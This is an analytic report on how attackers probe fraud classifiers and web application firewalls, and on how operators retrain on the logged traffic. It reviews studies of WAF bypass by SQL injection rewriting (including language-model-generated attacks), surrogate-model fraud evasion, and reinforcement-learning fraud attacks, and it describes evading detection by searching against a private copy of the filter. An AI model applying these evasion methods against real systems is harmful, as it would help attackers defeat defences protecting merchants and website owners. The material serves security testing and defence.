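# Probing of fraud classifiers and web application firewalls, and training on the logged interactions

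## What fraud classifiers and web application firewalls decide, and what they log

A fraud classifier is software that estimates whether a payment is fraudulent, after the customer presses "pay" and before the shop confirms the order. A web application firewall (WAF) is software that sits between the internet and a website and checks each incoming request for signs of an attack. The two were developed in different industries and read different data, but both score input from a stranger, who learns almost immediately whether it passed. The sender and the system's operator can each record these exchanges, and a large enough collection of records can be used as training data.

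Probing means sending inputs to a deployed system to learn from its responses. Someone with a batch of stolen cards can see which payments go through, and someone attacking a website can see which requests reach it. The operator also records these attempts, along with many legitimate ones, and may later retrain its model on those records. How much either side can learn depends on how the system decides and what it stores.

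The European Central Bank, or ECB (2026), reported in March that nearly 90% of significant euro area banks (broadly, the large ones it supervises directly) use AI. More than half use it to detect fraud and cybercrime, ahead of marketing (around 50%), chatbots (40%) and credit scoring (30%). The fraud figure counts banks rather than payments and includes cybercrime, so it doesn't show how much of the checking a model does at any one bank.

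### From card payment to decision

Suppose a customer pays €180 for headphones at an online shop. In the usual design, as *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the system first turns this payment into two kinds of numbers. Raw features come from the payment itself, such as the amount, the card's brand and the merchant's country. Aggregated features come from earlier payments, which the system can look up because every card and merchant terminal has an identifier. These can include how many times the card has paid in the last day and how €180 compares with what its holder normally spends, so whether a purchase looks unusual depends partly on the card's history.

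*FRAUD-RLA* divides a payment's features by what the sender knows and controls. It writes a payment as x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩, where x_c holds the features the sender controls (the amount), x_k those the sender knows but cannot change (the card number), and x_u those the sender does not know, chiefly the history behind the aggregated features. A thief who has only just obtained a card therefore sees only part of the input, and two payments that look identical to the thief can get different decisions. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had planted malware on the victim's device and could read the card's history there. Lunghi and colleagues think this takes too much work to do at scale, which seems reasonable, but an attacker who did the work could still read the history.

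The features then go to a set of hand-written rules and a trained model. In the formal version, each returns 0 for "genuine" or 1 for "fraud", and the payment passes only if both return 0.

Commercial products are more complicated because merchants can add their own rules to the model. *Fraud prevention rules*, a documentation page from the large payment processor Stripe, gives examples of rules a merchant might write, such as blocking cards issued outside the merchant's country, reviewing any payment above 1,000 US dollars made with a prepaid card, and allowing everything that comes from the merchant's own call centre. Other rules ask the customer for 3D Secure, an extra authentication step. The order of the rules also matters, because Stripe explains that a payment that matches an allow rule skips the block and review rules. An allow rule can also let through a payment that the model would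 have blocked, so an approval in the records doesn't prove that the model rated the payment as safe.

In other products, each matching rule adds points to a score. *How do I know what score to assign to my risk rules?*, a help page from Adyen, another payment company, gives a block threshold of 100 points. A rule worth 100 blocks a payment by itself, while one worth less than 50 marks only mildly suspicious behaviour and counts towards a block when other rules also match.

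The trained model outputs a score, and the merchant's thresholds and rules determine what happens next. Stripe's *Supported attributes* describes a scale from 0 (least risky) to 100, on which 65 and above is "elevated" and 75 and above is "highest" by default. If the headphones purchase scores 71, it is labelled "elevated". A lower blocking threshold catches more fraud but also turns away more honest customers, which raises the false positive rate, the share of legitimate inputs that the system blocks. In *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) found decision trees and neural networks in use for fraud at 13 banks that attended supervisors' workshops, but they warn against generalising from so few.

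A payment is approved, declined or sent for human review. Some operators may hold a payment until someone has reviewed it, but Stripe processes a payment that matches a review rule and then places it in a queue for someone to look at. ECB Banking Supervision (2025) describes a similar division of labour at banks, where models raise alerts in real time and expert investigators follow them up. Usually, no person looks at a payment that raises no alert.

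This last point separates fraud from much of the research on fooling classifiers, which began with images. In that early work, an attacker had to alter a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Lunghi and colleagues assume that investigators see only the payments most likely to be fraudulent, so a fraudster doesn't have to hide changes from people in the same way. But a failed attempt does the fraudster more harm, because the system may block the card along with the payment, and the supply of stolen cards is limited.

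### From web request to decision

When someone submits a form on a website, the browser sends a request with an address, headers (short labelled lines that describe the request) and a body containing what the person typed. In SQL injection, the classic attack through a form, an attacker types fragments of a database command, and a badly written application runs them as if its own programmers had written them.

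Many firewalls look for such text with the Core Rule Set (CRS), an open-source collection of rules from the web security foundation OWASP. Montaruli, Floris and colleagues (2023), in *ModSec-AdvLearn*, count 319 rules in version 4.0.0. Of these, 170 target injection attacks, and 62 target SQL injection in particular. The open-source firewalls ModSecurity and Coraza use the CRS, as do commercial firewalls from Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare. Each rule describes a pattern of characters. The operator chooses one of four "paranoia levels". Each higher level adds stricter rules to those of the levels below it, which catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

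According to CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, each rule that matches a request adds points to a running total rather than blocking the request directly. The number of points depends on the severity assigned to the rule: 5 for critical, 4 for error, 3 for warning and 2 for notice. After all the rules for incoming requests have run, the firewall denies the request if the total is at or above a threshold, for which the recommended value is 5.

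- One critical match: 5. The request reaches the threshold and the firewall denies it.
- Two notices: 2 + 2 = 4. The request passes.
- One notice and one warning: 2 + 3 = 5. The firewall denies it.

The firewall then does the same with the application's response, using a separate total and a default threshold of 4. The application has already handled the request by then, so the firewall can only withhold the response.

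The threshold of 5 is low enough to catch attacks that trigger only one rule. An SQL injection attempt tends to trigger several and can easily score 15 or 20 points, but a rarer attack may be covered by a single rule and score exactly 5, so a threshold of 10 would miss it. The CRS project therefore advises operators to raise the threshold only temporarily, while they hunt down false positives. A common practice is to start with a very high threshold, even 10,000, and lower it in steps as they fix the rules that misfire on legitimate traffic.

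Nearly all of these rules detect attacks, and anything they fail to detect gets through. An allowlist policy instead defines acceptable input and blocks everything else. One CRS rule comes close to this by matching any request whose Content-Length header, which gives the size of the request's body, contains anything but digits. It needs no list of malicious values because it describes the only legitimate form. An operator could apply the same approach to a whole application, allowing only digits in the quantity field and only a valid date in the date field.

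A rule that recognises attacks can miss a new one, whereas an allowlist can block legitimate input it doesn't cover, such as a customer's unusual surname or input from a form that the developers changed last night. Somebody also has to write the allowlist and keep it current, which is why some firewalls are designed to learn one from traffic.

### What the interaction log holds

An interaction log stores an input, the system's score and decision, and any later outcome. The operator does not get all of this information at once.

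| Part of the record | Card payment | Web request | When the operator has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Amount, merchant, card and terminal identifiers | Address, headers and usually the body | On arrival |
| What the system computed | Aggregated features, matching rules | Matching rules and the text that set them off | Before the decision |
| Score | Model score or rule points | Anomaly score | Before the decision |
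| Decision | Approve, decline or review | Pass or deny | At once |
| Human finding | An investigator's verdict | An engineer's verdict on an alert | Later, for the few cases that someone examines |
| Outcome | Refund, fraud report or chargeback | A discovered break-in, or a complaint about a blocked page | Often weeks later, or never |

The last row causes most of the problems. A chargeback is a payment reversed after the cardholder disputes it, and it is often the first sign that an approved payment was fraudulent. Until then, the record looks just like that of an honest purchase. Stripe's reporting therefore defines "succeeded" payments as those that went through and have not yet turned out to be fraudulent or been refunded. Because the label is provisional, an operator that retrains too early will train on some frauds marked as genuine. Web requests have no equivalent of the chargeback,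 since no cardholder later reports that a particular request was an attack.

Firewall logs also have gaps that a person training on them could easily miss. CRS rules typically log each match, with the rule's number, the text that caused it and the address requested, so an operator who wants examples of ordinary traffic has to collect them elsewhere. If the operator turns on "early blocking", an option that denies a bad request as soon as the firewall has read its headers, the firewall never inspects the body and the log has no record of what it contained. On Microsoft Azure, the operator's custom rules run before the CRS, and a match ends the processing there, so those requests have no CRS score. A training script that replaces the missing scores with zeros would wrongly treat those requests as if the CRS had checked them and found no match.

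The sender can also keep a log. It holds the inputs the sender chose and the answers that came back, usually as hard labels, meaning the decision alone (pass or block, approve or decline) without a score. It lacks the aggregated features in the operator's log, but the sender knows from the start whether each input was malicious, which the operator may take weeks to discover.

### Who can train on the records

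*FRAUD-RLA* models the sender of a payment as a reinforcement learner, a program that tries actions, receives rewards and comes to favour the actions that earned them. The sender's actions are choices of the features it can control, and the reward is 1 if the payment passes and 0 if the system blocks it. In most research on evading classifiers, the attacker sends practice queries before launching the attack. Lunghi and colleagues instead treat every payment as both a query and an attempted fraud, so the learner has to earn money while it is still finding out what works. A sender with enough data may instead build a surrogate model that imitates the target, and try inputs on it first.

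The operator can learn from the same exchanges by retraining. None of the 13 banks in the workshops that Singh and colleagues report on lets its models keep learning by themselves after deployment, though the banks' reviewers do feed their findings back to improve the models. At these banks, people decide whether to retrain, so they have a chance to look at the data first. Banks outside this small sample may be less strict.

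Third parties such as security vendors and payment processors see the traffic of many customers and can train one model on all of it. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes a model that learns from new purchase patterns and uses merchants' fraud reports, so one shop's label can affect the scores of payments at another. It is a little unclear how much banks depend on outside providers. The ECB finds that they rely more on external providers for fraud detection than for credit scoring, while Singh and colleagues found that the banks in their sample mostly built their models in house and often hosted them in another company's cloud. The developer of an AI agent is a newer kind of third party. If an agent fills in checkout forms or sends web requests for its users, its developer may end up with a record of inputs and answers that closely resembles the sender's log, even though nobody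 meant to probe anything.

### Evasion, poisoning and the name of the subject

Evasion means getting an already trained model to classify a malicious input as legitimate. Poisoning means changing a model by placing chosen examples in its training data. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that evasion is the more pressing danger for payments, because outsiders generally cannot reach the training set and production systems handle so many payments that even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to inject enough examples to affect the model much.

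They base this argument on scale and did not test it by experiment. If a bank retrains on ten million payments, a thousand planted ones are one in ten thousand and would probably change little. But a firewall that learns what is normal for one small website may see only a few thousand requests in its training period, so a thousand planted requests would have a large effect. Evasion can also lead to poisoning. If a fraudulent payment passes today and nobody ever disputes it, the operator's next training set will contain it as an example of a genuine payment, even if no one intended to poison the data.

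This subject is sometimes called "attacker-driven adversarial training", but the term is not settled. It can mean that the attacker trains a model on the system's responses to find inputs that pass, or that the operator trains a model on the attacker's inputs to recognise them next time. Only the second fits the ordinary meaning of adversarial training, which is training a model on correctly labelled attack examples so that it recognises similar ones. Even then the fit is loose, because defenders normally produce the examples themselves. Montaruli and colleagues, for example, generated theirs with a testing tool and knew that every one was an attack. An operator who takes examples from live traffic has to work out which inputs were attacks, and may get it wrong.

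Both kinds of training can happen at the same time and work against each other. Fraud models need regular updates anyway because customers' habits change. Lunghi and colleagues point out that after a fraudster has had cards blocked while finding a pattern that works, the pattern may stop working once the operator installs the next version.

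## How attackers learn to pass a web application firewall

An attacker whose web request is blocked loses very little and can send a slightly different one a moment later, whereas a fraudster whose payment is declined can lose the card. Researchers have been automating this trial and error against firewalls for about a decade, mostly with SQL injection, so the results below may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

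### The search loop

The program starts with an attack that the firewall blocks. It changes how the attack is written without changing what it does to the database, sends the new version and reads the response. If the change helped, the program continues from that version; otherwise, it goes back to an earlier one. It repeats this until a version passes or it runs out of attempts.

This is possible because a database language has many ways of writing the same command. A search for products with a price above 10 returns the same list as a search for products where 10 is below the price, or where the price is above 5 + 5, but a firewall that looks for patterns of characters receives three different texts. A command with ten places where the writer can choose among three spellings has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions.

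To avoid sending all 59,049 requests, the program needs a way to tell which changes are promising. Suppose a classifier blocks everything that scores above 0.5 and gives the original attack 0.98. One change lowers the score to 0.97 and another lowers it to 0.81. Both versions are still blocked, but the second is the better one to build on. If the firewall returns only a hard label, the sender learns "blocked" in both cases and has no reason to prefer either. In *WAF-A-MoLE*, Demetrio, Valenza and colleagues (2020) use the term "plateaus" for stretches where changing the attack doesn't change the response, and note that searches of this kind do badly when there are many of them.

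A firewall on the internet normally shows outsiders only the hard label. Seeing the scores requires running the model, which researchers and any attacker with a copy can do.

### Classifiers in the laboratory

Demetrio and colleagues built their tool for a target that returns a score. It keeps a queue of the versions of the attack that lowered the score, and always works on the lowest-scoring one next. They tried it on nine research classifiers, and built their own training data because none of the maintainers they contacted provided any. All nine classifiers recognised the starting attack with 100% confidence, and the tool got past all of them.

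The team also ran a program that made the same kinds of changes at random. For each classifier, they compared the best of a hundred random runs with a single run of the guided tool. Only the guided tool got past four of the classifiers, which represent a database command as a graph of its parts.

This is good evidence that a score helps the sender, but weak evidence about firewalls in use. The team used only one starting attack, so there is no success rate. One of the nine classifiers was right only about half the time and labelled nearly all legitimate commands as attacks, so no operator would have deployed it. The charts cover about 600 rounds of changes, and each round produced several candidates, so the number of requests would have been larger. The team measured how many attacks the CRS detected but did not run the search against it. Montaruli and colleagues later did, and found that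 guided search also gets past standard CRS configurations.

*SSQLi* (2023) used reinforcement learning, as Lunghi and colleagues did for payments. The learner has up to 100 steps to alter each attack, choosing among 14 kinds of change and receiving a reward based on the detector's result. The ten targets were eight machine-learning detectors and two mainly rule-based firewalls, ModSecurity and SafeDog, both at their default settings. Every target except SafeDog detected over 99% of the original attacks. After the changes, two of the machine-learning detectors caught fewer than 5%, while a detector that combines the votes of several models still caught about 60%. The highest share of attacks to pass any target was 97.39%.

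The learner went through its training attacks 50 times, with up to 100 steps each time, which allows up to 5,000 tests per attack. On the researchers' own computer this only takes time, but on somebody else's website it would leave a very conspicuous log.

It is also uncertain how many of the requests that passed could still do harm. *SSQLi* left out encoding changes because repeated encoding destroyed the original attack. The researchers showed that some rewritten commands still ran in a MySQL database, but they did not systematically run the requests that passed.

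### Learning from pass or block alone

*A Machine Learning-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Testing Web Application Firewalls*, by Appelt, Nguyen and colleagues, predates both of these studies and describes a way to search without a score. A program sends a varied batch of attacks and labels each one "passed" or "blocked". It then splits the attacks into fragments and trains decision trees to predict, from the fragments an attack contains, how likely it is to pass. The program uses this prediction in place of a score. It writes variations on the attacks with the highest predicted chance of passing, sends them, and retrains the trees on the results. The trees are a surrogate model of the firewall, trained only on the sender's own log.

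The team tested this on ModSecurity with the CRS and on a financial institution's firewall. The second is the more interesting target because its policy is close to an allowlist. It first checks that each value has the expected type and size (a card number, for example, must have 16 to 19 digits), and only then looks for known attack patterns. On these targets, the program found more distinct attacks that got through than random generation or two existing testing tools did.

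The financial institution's systems were too slow for that many tests, so Appelt and colleagues copied the firewall's filtering configuration to a faster environment, disabled functions such as logging, and put a mock application behind it. For one operation, the average response time fell from 457 milliseconds to 11. The researchers corrected their timings for the difference, and the filtering was the same as in the real system. But because logging was off, the experiment can't show whether the institution's staff would have noticed the tests.

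### Seven cloud firewalls

A group led from Zhejiang University ran the best-known test of commercial products and presented its tool at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2022. *AdvSQLi* (Qu, Ling and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results. The researchers set up seven firewalls in front of their own deliberately vulnerable website, and the only feedback they used was whether each request was passed or blocked.

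Their program breaks an attack into a tree of its grammatical parts and exchanges a part only for one that should have the same effect. It chooses which exchange to try next by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that the Go-playing program AlphaGo made famous. Each possible next step v′ from the current version v gets the value

Q(v′)/N(v′) + c·√(2 ln N(v)/N(v′)),

where Q is the total reward the step has earned so far, N counts how often the program has visited a version, and c is a constant. The first term favours steps that have worked. The second is large for steps that the program has rarely tried, so it doesn't settle too early on the first thing that passes.

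The table shows how often the search succeeded. The ranges are wide for some products because the team used two collections of attacks and four request formats, and some firewalls handled one format much worse than another.

| Firewall | Share of attacks the search got through | Response reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| F5 | 80–86% | Updated its rules within three weeks |
| Cyber Security Cloud | 70–77% | Confirmed the flaws and planned better rules |
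| Fortinet | 53–83% | Confirmed the flaws and planned to address some |
| Cloudflare | 21–58% | Deployed changes without giving details |
| AWS | 14–99.7% | Investigated and promised a change |
| Wallarm | 17–34% | Fixed the problem within about a month |
| ModSecurity with the CRS | 10–58% | Confirmed flaws and planned a new feature |

These percentages seem to cover only the attacks that the firewall blocked at first. In one format, Cloudflare's firewall let through 47.1% of the unmodified attacks in one collection, and the search had a success rate of 35.9%. That rate would be at least 47.1% if it included the attacks that had already passed. On this reading, about 66% of the collection got through in total (47.1% plus 35.9% of the remaining 52.9%).

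Dark Reading mixed up the two ranges in *Transforming SQL Queries Bypasses WAF Security* (2022). The article gives the tool's success rate as 3% to 63%, which matches the paper's rates for unaltered attacks. Further down, it gives a second range, 9% to nearly 100%, which matches the results of the search.

Against ModSecurity, a successful search took about 10 queries on average, compared with 19 to 33 for a version of Demetrio and colleagues' tool that made its changes at random. Qu and colleagues averaged only the attacks on which both programs succeeded, so these figures exclude failed searches, which can take many more queries. Still, ten requests are few enough to go unnoticed on a busy website.

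The team also ran a variant that combined the same exchanges at random. On one laboratory classifier that returned scores, the guided search succeeded with 91% of attacks and the random variant with 28%. On the seven firewalls, which returned only pass or block, the gap was never more than 24 percentage points, and against Cloudflare it was six or less. The targets differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score, but it is consistent with the idea that guidance helps less when the target returns less information. Hiding the score would still let many attacks through, since random changes alone got more than 60% of the blocked attacks past one commercial rule set.

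Of all these studies, this one checked most carefully whether the altered requests still worked. The researchers built six small web services with real databases, sent them roughly 10,000 altered requests from each of two tools, their own and an older one, and compared the responses with the result of the original attack. All the requests from their own tool still worked, but half of those from the older tool, which replaces pieces of text without parsing them, were broken after four steps. Any study that uses text replacement and counts every request that passes the firewall as a success will therefore overstate the danger, perhaps by a lot.

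This check is also limited, because its attacks came from a set of 100 that Qu and colleagues wrote by hand. The success rates in the table come from two much larger public collections, which the team could not run because they would have needed too many different databases. The team acknowledges that it cannot guarantee the same effect in every case.

### Language models as the writer

By 2026 researchers were using language models to write the variations. Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026), in *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, generated more than 240,000 attacks, mostly with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which were all more than a year old when the paper appeared in May. They ran about 2.2 million tests against two research classifiers, the commercial firewalls of Cloudflare and AWS, and the CRS at its three lowest paranoia levels on the ModSecurity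 and Coraza engines.

One of the new systems, RADAGAS, retrieves known attacks from a small library and has the model write new ones based on them. Another, RefleXQLi, has the model plan an attack and then passes the result to a second language model, which simulates the firewall and explains any rejection. In the published procedures, neither system revises an attack based on the real firewall's response. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can write attacks in advance, and a model that learned from the firewall's responses might do better.

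Success rates varied widely by target. The best system got 92% of its attacks past one research classifier, and a different system got 80% past the other. On the commercial firewalls, the highest rates were 49.5% for Cloudflare and 33% for AWS, each with a different system. Against the CRS at its lowest paranoia level, the new systems got between 0 and 5.7% of their attacks through. At the same level on ModSecurity, a scripted generator with no language model reached 12.9%, and GenSQLi, an earlier method that the researchers rebuilt with GPT-4o, reached 16.3%.

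Karakoc and Yilmaz rank RADAGAS with GPT-4o first, with a mean "bypass rate" of 22.73%. That mean combines the results for ten firewalls with an eleventh figure, the share of attacks that ran successfully on a MySQL database with no firewall in front of it. Over the ten firewalls alone, RADAGAS with GPT-4o averages 18.6%, just behind GenSQLi (18.7%) and further behind RefleXQLi (20.6%).

The separate column also shows how many attacks ran on the database at all, which was only 28% for RefleXQLi against 60 to 64% for RADAGAS. Multiplying these figures by the pass rates wouldn't give the share of attacks that both work and pass, because the broken attacks may pass most easily. The researchers checked all 813 of GenSQLi's attacks that passed ModSecurity at the lowest level. They found 11% malformed and dismissed another 29% as always-true conditions that pose no real threat. That dismissal is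 debatable, since always-true conditions can make a database return every record it holds, and Appelt and colleagues treat them as one of the three main kinds of SQL injection.

Repetition is another problem with the rates. Only 23% of the attacks from RADAGAS with GPT-4o were unique, so its 49.5% rate against Cloudflare may come from a few patterns counted repeatedly. A vendor could block many of these attacks with a few new rules.

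The starting material also mattered more than the model. In a further test, the researchers began with eleven attacks from the GenSQLi paper. Before any changes, these averaged 28.9% on the eleven-part measure, and RefleXQLi raised the average to 35.8%. About half of RefleXQLi's attacks now passed the AWS firewall. About half passed ModSecurity with the CRS at the lowest paranoia level, but none passed it at the second level.

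That last result is encouraging for operators, but the test sent no legitimate traffic, so it can't show how many customers the stricter level would have blocked. False positives can be a problem even at the lowest level. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (October 2026) sent a fixed set of requests to an older version of the CRS at that level. The CRS caught 113 of 117 attacks and also flagged 15 of 75 harmless requests. Four recent language models, used as detectors, caught 111 to 115 of the attacks and flagged 21 to 30 of the harmless requests. An operator who saw a fifth of ordinary requests flagged would start writing exceptions. Each exception can open a gap, so a firewall in use for years may be weaker than a fresh installation in a laboratory, or stronger if its operator has also added rules for that site.

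### Repairs and practice on a private copy

By the time of the 2022 talk, Cloudflare, F5 and Wallarm had fixed the problems that the Zhejiang group reported, according to Dark Reading. The other four vendors were still working on fixes, and the presenter said that the flaws were hard to patch. The group had also given the vendors patterns for detecting the most common changes. The 2024 paper reports the same status for all seven vendors.

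A co-leader of the CRS project confirmed that the rules had flaws, but said the project could do little about the part of the problem caused by the ModSecurity engine, which did not parse one data format in one part of a request. A researcher on the engine team answered that this was by design, though he agreed that it made good rules harder to write and said his team planned to add the feature. An operator who uses both the rules and the engine therefore has to wait for fixes from two teams. Other flaws affect only one version of a product. Dark Reading notes that vendors' standalone firewalls often did not have the same problems as the rule sets they sold through AWS.

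In the 2026 tests, which again included Cloudflare and AWS, the most successful systems got about half of their attacks past each. The attacks were different from the earlier ones, and the configurations probably were too, so this result doesn't show that the earlier repairs failed. But a rule that blocks one spelling of an attack leaves the others unblocked, so Appelt and colleagues tried to find as many distinct passing attacks as possible. Their program uses these attacks to identify the combination of fragments that lets a whole family through. An engineer can then write one rule against the family, though it must not block legitimate requests. In *Automatically Repairing Web Application Firewalls Based on Successful SQL Injection Attacks*, Appelt, Panichella and Briand cite research suggesting that rule sets are too complex for people to repair by hand, and propose automating the repairs.

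None of these studies had a defender who could react. The researchers used their own accounts and websites, so nobody cut them off after twenty blocked requests, as an operator who counts queries might. A real attacker could avoid being cut off, though, by running the whole search against a private copy of the firewall. ModSecurity and the CRS are free to download, and the Zhejiang group bought access to most of the commercial products. The attacker would then send the real target only the version that passed, and the target's log would hold a single request with no sign of the search behind it. The attacker cannot test in advance against rules that exist only at the target, such as a learned allowlist, which may stop requests that pass the CRS.

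## How attackers learn to pass a fraud classifier

Qu and colleagues needed only about ten requests for a successful search against ModSecurity. Ten payments are harder to make, because each one is a real attempt at fraud and a decline can leave the card unusable. Automatic checks also limit how often one card can be used, so a fraudster who wants to try many variations has to spread them over many cards.

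That makes the answers hard to interpret. If the system declines €180 on one card and approves €120 on another, the reason may be the lower amount or the second card's hidden history. Some aggregated features don't concern the card at all. In 2023 Lunghi and colleagues gave the example of the number of recent frauds at a merchant's terminal, which neither customers nor fraudsters normally know.

An approval is also less final than a pass from a firewall, because investigators may review the payment later and block the card. Lunghi and colleagues note that a fraudster with an unlimited supply of cards could get around most of these obstacles by using each card once, learning how card histories vary, and finishing before the operator updated the model. Real supplies are limited, and Lunghi and colleagues left open how many cards would be enough.

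### Practising on a surrogate

Attackers can waste fewer cards by trying each payment on a surrogate model first and sending only those it accepts. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, tested this on online bank transfers. They had about a million real transfers from one banking group, covering two periods. The data contained no frauds, so they added artificial ones designed with the bank's experts. They trained five detectors on the newer data and also tested Banksealer, which the bank was using at the time. The simulated attacker's surrogate was a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) trained on the older data with different features.

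The attacker also had a month of each victim's transfers, obtained through malware or phishing. The attacker's program used this history to estimate the aggregated features that the bank would compute for a planned transfer. It then ran the transfer through the surrogate and dropped it if the surrogate classified it as fraudulent. The attacker could freely choose only the amount and the time. The surrogate was fully trained beforehand, so its training did not use the bank's responses.

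The table shows how many ordinary artificial frauds each detector caught, and how many it caught when the surrogate had screened the frauds first. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the stolen money into transfers.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught | Screened frauds caught | Attacked customers for whom it detected the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 37–40% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost (trees that correct one another's errors) | 94% | 13–20% | 26–69% |
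| Active learning (anomaly detector plus random forest) | 90% | 16–46% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 87% | 11–15% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features) | 46% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer | 12% | 5–25% | 6–26% |

The last column matters most to a fraudster who plans several transfers from the same account. If each of five transfers independently has a 60% chance of passing, all five pass only 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time. The chances were not independent in the simulation, but even in the attacker's best case, the random forest missed the whole series for only 32% of victims. Carminati and colleagues consider this too risky for a real criminal, who could face prosecution.

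The bottom two rows are weak evidence about surrogates, because these detectors also missed most ordinary fraud. The team had left Banksealer with the bank analysts' settings, under which it mainly treated transfers from abroad as suspicious. In one scenario it caught 25% of the screened frauds, about twice its rate for ordinary ones. The two sets of frauds differed in other ways, but there is little reason to think the surrogate helped much in that scenario.

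Carminati and colleagues also gave the attacker the target's training data or its exact features, but this made little difference, and between 52% and 65% of the screened transfers still passed the random forest. The extra information may have added little because the attacker with "zero knowledge" already had old data from the same bank. An attacker with another bank's data might do worse, but the team had no second bank to test this on.

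An attacker with a complete copy of the detector was never caught, because the surrogate and the target were the same model. A good detector still limits the losses after someone has stolen it, because the attacker has to give up the transfers that the copy rejects. The copy of the random forest rejected 61–69% of the planned transfers, while the copy of the logistic regression rejected at most about 3%.

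### Changes that a payer cannot make

Much of the research on fooling classifiers uses adversarial examples, which are inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The algorithm can change any pixel in a picture, but its changes to payment data may be impossible to produce with real payments. For example, it may change the number of payments made with a card that day from three to 2.4. Even when each value is possible, the altered features may be inconsistent with one another.

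In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a public set of 284,807 European card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. Their algorithm altered frauds to get them past a logistic regression, which cut the share of frauds the regression caught from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered frauds that got past it, 34 also got past a random forest trained on the same data.

But 28 of the 30 features in this dataset are mathematical mixtures that the publishers made from the original features to protect customers. The algorithm changed each of these mixtures by about 2.2 units, and nobody knows what payment would have that effect, or whether one exists. Fok and colleagues show that two models trained on the same numbers can share weaknesses, but their 94% doesn't measure how often fraudsters would succeed.

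Carminati and colleagues ran a related test with a hypothetical bank insider who could insert aggregated features directly. The strongest of three standard methods fooled its target model 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of its examples also fooled a different model. Transfer between models therefore seems to depend heavily on the models and data.

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and their colleagues at Sony adapted three algorithms from image research to change only the fields that a sender can edit. They also corrected impossible values, such as a negative count. Unlike Lunghi and colleagues, they assumed that a human reviewer might see the transaction, so they steered the changes away from fields that a reviewer would probably check.

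Before these adaptations, none of the attacks worked. The algorithms stopped as soon as the fraud score fell below 0.5, but the researchers' model rejected anything above 0.192, so an algorithm could stop at an example scoring 0.4, which the model would still reject. Once the team supplied the real threshold, all three algorithms succeeded every time. The test used a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications in which rejected applicants stood in for fraudsters. The model was also weak, since more than half of the applications it flagged were sound.

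The more useful test was on a fraud detection system in live use, which Cartella and colleagues do not describe for security reasons. They used a surrogate model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted six (13.6%). With so few cases, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. The team also assumed that the attacker had the training data, so an outsider would probably have done worse. This is still one of the few measurements on a real system, and the acceptance rate is far below the rates from the laboratory.

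### Learning from approvals

FRAUD-RLA needs neither a bank's data nor the victim's history, because it learns only from the answers to its own payments. With a payment split as before into controlled (x_c), known (x_k) and unknown (x_u) features, and f as the system's decision (0 for pass, 1 for block), the learner's reward is

r = 1 − f(x_c, x_k, x_u).

On each attempt, the learner receives x_k, and a small neural network uses it to produce a bell-shaped probability distribution over the features in x_c. The centre is the current best guess, and the width determines how far the values tried tend to be from it. The learner draws one set of values, submits the payment and records the reward. Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then updates the network so that values that passed are more likely to be drawn again. Since the learner has no access to x_u,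 it can only learn which choices pass most often across many card histories.

Lunghi and colleagues tested this on payments from a program that simulates customers and terminals. The target combined a trained model with a rule that rejected extreme values. They compared FRAUD-RLA with mimicry, in which the fraudster copies the general pattern of genuine payments without learning from the target's responses. The table gives the average share of attempts that passed, counted from the first attempt.

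| Features the sender controls | Model | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random forest | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| All | Neural network | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Payment only; customer and terminal features unknown | Random forest | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Payment only; customer and terminal features unknown | Neural network | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

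These are running averages, so the 0.75 in the first row includes the learner's poor start. About 370 of the first 1,000 attempts passed and about 3,000 of all 4,000, so roughly 88% of the last 3,000 must have passed. The learner failed about 630 times in the first 1,000 attempts and about 1,000 times overall. If every decline made a card unusable, the fraudster would have used up about 1,000 cards. Someone with a sample of genuine payments could have done better from the start with mimicry.

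In that row, the sender controls even the card's history, which is unrealistic. The third row is closer to what a thief with a stolen card can do. There, the learner learned almost nothing from 4,000 attempts, and its success rate ended only slightly above that of mimicry. Against the neural network, with the same features hidden, four out of five payments passed within the first 300 attempts.

### What this means for the choice of model

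The operator would have had no warning from an ordinary test. On simulated payments without an attacker, both models classified 89% of payments correctly, and the forest caught 82% of frauds while the neural network caught 81%.

Hidden features evidently protect a model only if it gives them enough weight. Lunghi and colleagues don't establish why the neural network failed here. It may be because the network adds up weighted inputs, so a well-chosen amount can outweigh a suspicious history, whereas many trees in a forest may predict fraud from the history alone. The researchers are now working on classifiers that rely more on features the attacker cannot control or see.

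Carminati and colleagues' results also give banks some reason to use random forests, since the forest held up best in their tests even though the surrogate was itself a random forest. But decision trees alone don't make a classifier hard to fool, because XGBoost also consists of them and did only slightly better than the neural network.

The forest's lead also shrank on real data. Lunghi and colleagues ran FRAUD-RLA on the same scrambled card payments that Fok and colleagues used. Across 4,000 attempts, the forest let through 64% to 91%, depending on how many features the sender controlled, and the neural network let through 93% to 96%. Because the scrambling had removed the features' meaning, the researchers chose the controllable ones at random. These figures may therefore be no closer to a real attack than those from the simulator, but they show that a forest can fail badly too. An operator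 would learn more by running such a test on its own model and varying only the features that a thief could really set.

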